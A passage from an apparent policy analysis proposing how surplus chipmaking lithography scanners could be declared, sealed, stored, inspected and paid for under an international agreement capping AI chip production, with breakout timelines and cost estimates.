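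The Netherlands could also undermine a cap by letting ASML's engineers help an ally restart sealed scanners. An agreement that relied on ASML's cooperation would therefore need commitments from the Dutch government as well as from the states that own the scanners.

### Thirty scanners at once

Suppose that the owners of the 30 scanners made surplus by halving AI chip output break all the seals on the same day. By the earlier estimate, each scanner can support about 8,600 Rubin accelerators a month. Assume that wafers take three months to go through the plant and that packaging takes another month. The number of extra chips after a year is then

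extra chips = 30 × 8,600 × (12 − *R* − 4)

with *R* in months. This treats the scanners as reaching full output immediately after requalification, and assumes that the rest of each plant can keep up.

| State of the scanners | Assumed *R* | First extra chips | Total after a year |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Power on | 1 month | Month 6 | 1.8 million |
| Switched off in place | 2 months | Month 7 | 1.5 million |
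| In crates | 7 months | Month 12 | 260,000 |

The scanners still running under the cap would support about 3.1 million Rubins over the same year. Restarting the powered machines would raise output by almost 60 percent, enough to fill roughly five more gigawatts of data centres. If the owners had stockpiled half-finished wafers, they would save a month and a half and gain another 390,000 chips.

The total for crated scanners is probably too high, because at ASML's 2026 delivery rate, its crews worldwide can install only five or six EUV scanners a month. Even if they stopped all other installations and completed five of the crated scanners each month, only the first five would produce chips before the year ended, about 43,000 in all.

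A single state could not easily carry out this plan, because the scanners would be split between TSMC and the memory makers. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea would probably have to act together. If TSMC restarted its share alone, it could make almost as many processors, but only while it had enough stockpiled memory to package with them.

Other states would need to detect the breach, which might take a day with electronic seals or daily visits, and then respond. The Iran deal allowed a party to restore UN sanctions in 30 days, and the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to change their rules. A powered scanner could be back in normal production within 30 days. A switched-off one would probably take more than 30 days but less than 150. Only crated scanners would take longer than 150 days, and the fastest restart would exceed that by only a few days.

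The third premise compares the response time with *R*, but other states could still act before the restarted scanners produced any finished chips. In the worked case, the first extra chips from powered scanners appear after about 152 days. Detection in one day and a response in 150 would leave almost no margin, and a stock of half-finished wafers would remove it. A response that relied on withholding spare parts would take even longer to have an effect. A working remote shut-off would be much faster if the parties had agreed in advance when ASML must use it.

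Governments may also take far longer than 150 days to respond. The dispute over servicing in China has lasted 32 months, although it is a pessimistic guide because the governments involved never agreed on a rule against servicing. A response that slow would give the 30 scanners time to support about 7 million extra Rubins if their owners had kept them powered, or about 4.8 million if their owners had crated them.

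## How scanners could be declared, sealed and paid for

No published proposal seems to provide for the sealed storage of scanners. Several call for counting scanners, limiting what chip factories make or closing the factories, but they leave open what should happen to surplus scanners that stay intact.

### What existing proposals cover

Some proposals would help inspectors establish how many scanners a party has. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum chip output from its number of lithography machines, or even its floor area. They also cite the IAEA's seals as a precedent for inspecting hardware, but they mean hardware in data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors check a factory's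 claimed capacity through inventory audits, cameras and interviews. They think these checks could be ready in less than a year, and a system for tracking EUV machines and other inputs through the supply chain in one to three years.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives some reason for confidence in declarations. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although an earlier system that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker applies these lessons to the use of AI chips.

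Other proposals would limit production. Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets a council, initially the United States and China, cap the yearly output of AI chips so that no party builds up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. But the cap applies to chips, so an owner could comply and still keep every scanner ready to print. The article also ends monitoring once a factory has closed or switched to other products under supervision. For stored scanners, monitoring would have to continue, because they matter most after production stops. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would combine national production quotas with a register of chipmaking equipment, with EUV scanners at the top.

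More drastic plans would stop production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* outlines a moratorium on new AI chips and says there is no technological obstacle to verifying that a factory has shut down, since satellite images and electricity use would show it. Satellite images could not show which scanners were idle in a factory that kept running. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that light monitoring of a few suppliers would be enough to prevent secret production. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* suggests getting rid of the factories.

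*How to Catch a GPU* sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories, none of which covers stored manufacturing equipment. By its count, two of the proposals include production caps and three include inspections of chip factories, but none includes both. The closest idea to sealed storage is Barnett's (2026) suggestion in *The Closing Window* that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it.

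*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares restricting access to lithography with restricting access to enrichment technology, but calls the parallel imperfect. Like most writing on scanners, it is about who may obtain them. A Dutch newspaper article on the same question proposed selling ASML's best machines only to organisations that develop AI safely and under democratic control. Van Gerven (2026) replied in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* that only international agreements could restrain AI.

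The five clauses below are a sketch that combines parts of these proposals with lessons from Iran. No government or research group has put them forward. They are written for an agreement that already limits AI chips, other advanced chips and deliveries of new scanners.

### A baseline inventory

Each party would declare all EUV and immersion DUV scanners, spare lasers and spare projection optics on its territory, and list each scanner's serial number, model, upgrades and location. DUV machines already in use matter enough that AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* recommends restricting their servicing in China.

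Inspectors would compare the declarations with the sales, shipping and service records of ASML, Nikon and Canon. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a similar check for AI chips, in which an auditor traces a random sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading, carrier tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. They rate this method as weak by itself because companies can forge documents, and they rate site visits much higher. Only a few hundred EUV scanners exist, so inspectors could visit all of them.

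A matching serial number does not prove that a machine is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial-number stickers. A chipmaker could similarly hand over the shell of a scanner for sealing and keep its best parts. To rule this out, inspectors could watch each scanner print a test wafer before sealing the machine. The wafer would also record the scanner's condition, in case the owner later blamed inspectors for damaging it.

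Inspectors would also need access to the factories that build Chinese scanners, because ASML's records don't cover those scanners. TrendForce cites a July 2026 Reuters report that a state-backed company, Shanghai Aishengna, is leading the production of Chinese immersion scanners. The American think tank CNAS (2025) mentions a Chinese EUV prototype and an immersion scanner that the chipmaker SMIC was testing. CNAS also notes that lithography tools take years to become commercially viable, so inspectors may still have time to get access before the number of Chinese scanners grows.

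Even the number of ASML's EUV machines in China is in dispute. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives the US government believed one could be operating there. ASML denied it. A full inventory could resolve such a dispute. If inspectors found every scanner where ASML said it was, any EUV machine in China would have to be Chinese-made or assembled from parts.

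### Where to keep the machines

The parties could store surplus scanners in the chip plant, in a depot abroad or with the manufacturer.

| Place | Restart time | Who could refuse to release the scanner | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | 1–4 weeks with power, 1–3 months without | Nobody outside the owner's country | Other states have little time to respond |
| Depot abroad | 5–9 months, plus shipping | The host country | The owner may never get the scanner back |
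| ASML | 5–9 months, plus shipping | The Dutch government | ASML needs its clean rooms and crews for other work |

For EUV machines, combining these options looks better than using any one alone. The scanner would stay under vacuum in the plant while its drive laser went to a depot abroad. The inventory therefore has to include spare lasers.

The same arrangement would be less secure for DUV scanners, because owners could look for used lasers or Chinese replacements. But DUV scanners seem to tolerate dismantling better, so the parties could send whole machines abroad in crates.

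Owners would worry that the host might keep their property for political reasons. The agreement could reassure them by dividing the equipment among several hosts and requiring its return when the cap expired. But a host that sided with the owner could send the equipment back early, so other states would need inspectors at the depot as well as at the plant.

Taiwan presents a special problem because China does not recognise it as a state, and TSMC would own about half of the surplus EUV scanners in the earlier example. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI. It would probably require international inspectors, since Taiwan is unlikely to let Chinese officials into TSMC's plants.

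### Seals and cameras in a clean room

Inspectors could put electronic seals on the points where wafers, masks and the laser beam enter a scanner. Technicians could then maintain the scanner without breaking a seal, while a power meter would reveal a restart. The owner would announce each maintenance visit and list the parts technicians planned to open, and inspectors would check the scanner afterwards.

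Avellar and Grunewald describe a surveillance system called a laser curtain, which nuclear inspectors use to monitor a virtual boundary around stored items with cameras and laser scanners. In a chip plant, the cameras could point only at the sealed machine while the lasers detected anyone who approached it. Because AI can now generate fake video in real time, Avellar and Grunewald also recommend cameras whose identity can be verified cryptographically, each within view of at least one other. The devices must not shed particles or give off vapours, so the chipmaker would need to test them before they entered the clean room.

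Chipmakers would still object to inspectors and cameras near their production lines, because competitors could learn a lot from the choice and arrangement of machines. Baker responds to such concerns by arguing that states have already shared more sensitive information. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But Baker also thinks states are less willing to accept costly verification for AI, because they currently give it lower priority. And a production line may reveal more about a manufacturing process than a base's location reveals about a weapon.

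The nuclear experience is therefore a better precedent for giving inspectors limited access than for giving them free access. Chipmakers could put partitions around the sealed scanners and give inspectors a separate entrance. They would have to partition off EUV machines where they stand, because moving one means taking it apart.

Crated scanners would be easier to guard without revealing secrets, because inspectors could watch the depot's gates. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors monitor factory gates continuously. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A whole EUV scanner would be too heavy to smuggle out easily, but a thief might remove a valuable part.

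### Replacing a scanner that fails

An owner could take a scanner out of storage to replace a failed one once inspectors had confirmed the failure, as Iran could with its centrifuges. The two scanners would have to match in output, since newer models print much more than older ones.

Failure is also harder to define for a scanner. A crashed centrifuge is scrap, but technicians can rebuild a scanner part by part. A chipmaker could declare a worn machine beyond repair, unseal a better one and then quietly fix the first. To prevent this, the failed scanner would go under seal in place of the one removed, and ASML would have to certify that repairing it was impractical. ASML would have little reason to help owners cheat, because it earns money from repairs and the cap would limit its sales of new machines.

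Replacing failed scanners could quickly use up a small reserve. Suppose 300 EUV scanners are running and 2 percent fail each year. Owners would need six replacements a year, and a reserve of 30 would have no working scanners left after five years. Other states might welcome this, since the stored scanners could no longer be restarted suddenly. But a cap that lasted longer than five years would have to let ASML deliver replacements.

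The agreement could also let owners take parts from sealed scanners to repair working ones. This would give owners some benefit from storage and make the sealed scanners harder to restart.

### Notice before removal

A government would have to give 180 days' notice before leaving the agreement, or before anyone in its country unsealed a scanner for purposes other than upkeep or replacement. The seals would stay on during that time. The notice period is longer than the MATCH Act's 150 days and the eight days' notice that Iran gave in 2021.

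No wording can stop a government that wants a head start from ignoring the requirement to give notice before opening a seal. But if a seal were opened without notice, other states would not have to debate the owner's motives, as they might have done over Iran. If the cameras or electronic seals stopped transmitting, the owner should have perhaps three days to let inspectors in, after which the agreement would treat the seals as broken.

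The response to a violation must not depend on a vote. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a joint penalty against itself. The Iran deal avoided this problem by letting one party's complaint trigger the process for restoring UN sanctions. If the Dutch government agreed in advance, the inspectors' report could automatically require ASML to stop supplying parts and service and to use its reported remote shut-off.

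Another automatic response would be to let the other parties unseal as many scanners as the violator had. They could do this without anyone's help and would probably want to, so the threat is believable. But carrying it out would double the number of scanners unsealed and probably end the cap.

### What a sealed scanner costs

The owner's losses from the cap are separate from the cost of storage, because the industry would lose the same chip sales whether the owners stored the surplus scanners or scrapped them. In the earlier example, the 30 surplus scanners could have supported production of 3.1 million of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. At that price, the lost chips would be worth about $97 billion a year.

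Scarcity would raise chip prices, which would make up for some of the loss. If halving the supply of chips doubled their price, total revenue would stay the same and manufacturing costs would fall. The chip industry as a whole might then lose little or even gain, and its customers would bear the cost.

For storage itself, take a scanner worth $350 million, the reported price in 2023. Assume that it loses 15 percent of its value each year and that the owner could earn 8 percent a year on the money tied up in it. Electricity costs about $0.6 million a year in the low-power mode described earlier, and servicing costs an assumed $5 million. If V is the value at the start of the year, in millions of dollars, then

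yearly cost = (0.15 + 0.08) × V + 5.6

| Year in storage | Value at start of year | Lost value and return | Upkeep | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $350 million | $80 million | $5.6 million | $86 million |
| 5 | $183 million | $42 million | $5.6 million | $48 million |
| 10 | $81 million | $19 million | $5.6 million | $24 million |

Thirty such scanners would cost about $2.6 billion in the first year, less than 3 percent of the value of the lost chips. The estimate depends mostly on how fast scanners lose value, which is hard to predict under a cap. Used machines might become more valuable if ASML could not deliver new ones, or nearly worthless if nobody expected the cap to end.

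Owners would try to seal their oldest machines and keep the best ones running. High-NA scanners can cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026), so they would be among the last an owner offered to seal. The cap would have to specify how much printing capacity each owner must seal, or owners would comply by sealing machines of little use to them.

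An owner that expected a short cap might choose storage over scrapping even without any payment. After five years it would have spent $28 million on upkeep and would have a scanner worth $155 million if it could use or sell it again. Leaving out interest and any scrap value, paying for upkeep makes sense if the owner sees at least an 18 percent chance of being able to do so. After ten years it would have spent $56 million on a scanner worth $69 million, so the chance would have to be at least 81 percent. For a long cap, most owners would want either a subsidy or permission to scrap.

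### Who would pay

Governments may be legally required to compensate owners. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, a rule Scher and colleagues mention when they discuss moving AI chips into monitored data centres. American courts would have to decide whether sealing a scanner counts as taking it, but most of the surplus EUV machines would be in Taiwan and South Korea.

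In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the council would fund the regular budget with members' contributions. If that budget also covered compensation, the United States and China would be paying TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to keep machines idle. China would have reason to object, since export controls have stopped it from buying any EUV scanners.

A levy on the AI chips still allowed under the cap would avoid this dispute. Raising $2.6 billion from 3.1 million Rubins a year would take about $830 a chip, less than 3 percent of the H100's price in 2025. Chipmakers that gained from higher prices would then help pay those with idle scanners. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention an American precedent, the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less. The government raised the money by taxing crop processors, until the Supreme Court struck down the tax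 in 1936. A levy on chips would need a firmer legal basis in each country that collected it.

Owners should receive the money each year, after inspectors confirm that the seals are intact. A single payment at the start would give them no reason to keep the scanners sealed.

Even yearly payments could not match what an owner might earn by breaking the seals. The 8,600 Rubins that one scanner can support each month would be worth some $270 million at the H100's price. An owner who received only a tenth of that would earn $27 million a month, compared with about $7 million in compensation. Governments would therefore have to back the payments with heavy penalties for companies that break the seals. Neither payments nor penalties would do much to restrain a government that wanted the chips itself and ordered its companies to restart the scanners.

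### What ageing changes

Storage gets cheaper as scanners age, but the machines may also become less worth guarding. Suppose owners can replace their working scanners with newer models, and 300 running machines eventually print twice as much as they did at the start. Restarting the 30 sealed scanners would then add 5 percent to total capacity instead of 10 percent. At some point, paying owners to scrap the sealed scanners would cost less than inspecting and maintaining them.

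If the agreement stops new deliveries, sealed scanners become relatively more important, because the running machines wear out while the sealed ones mostly do not. If six of the 300 running scanners failed each year and none were replaced from storage, 240 would still be running after ten years, and the 30 in storage could add 12.5 percent to their capacity.

Progress in AI software also makes old scanners more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a chip from a scanner restarted after three years could do the work of 27 such chips at the time of sealing. Chips allowed under the cap would improve by the same factor, so the owner's relative advantage would not grow. But if the aim is to keep anyone from building an AI above a certain level of ability, a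 few old scanners could eventually be enough to defeat it. Barnett and Scher and colleagues both propose restricting AI research to slow this progress. Without such restrictions, an agreement should not release sealed scanners for use merely because they are old, though it could safely let owners scrap them at any time.
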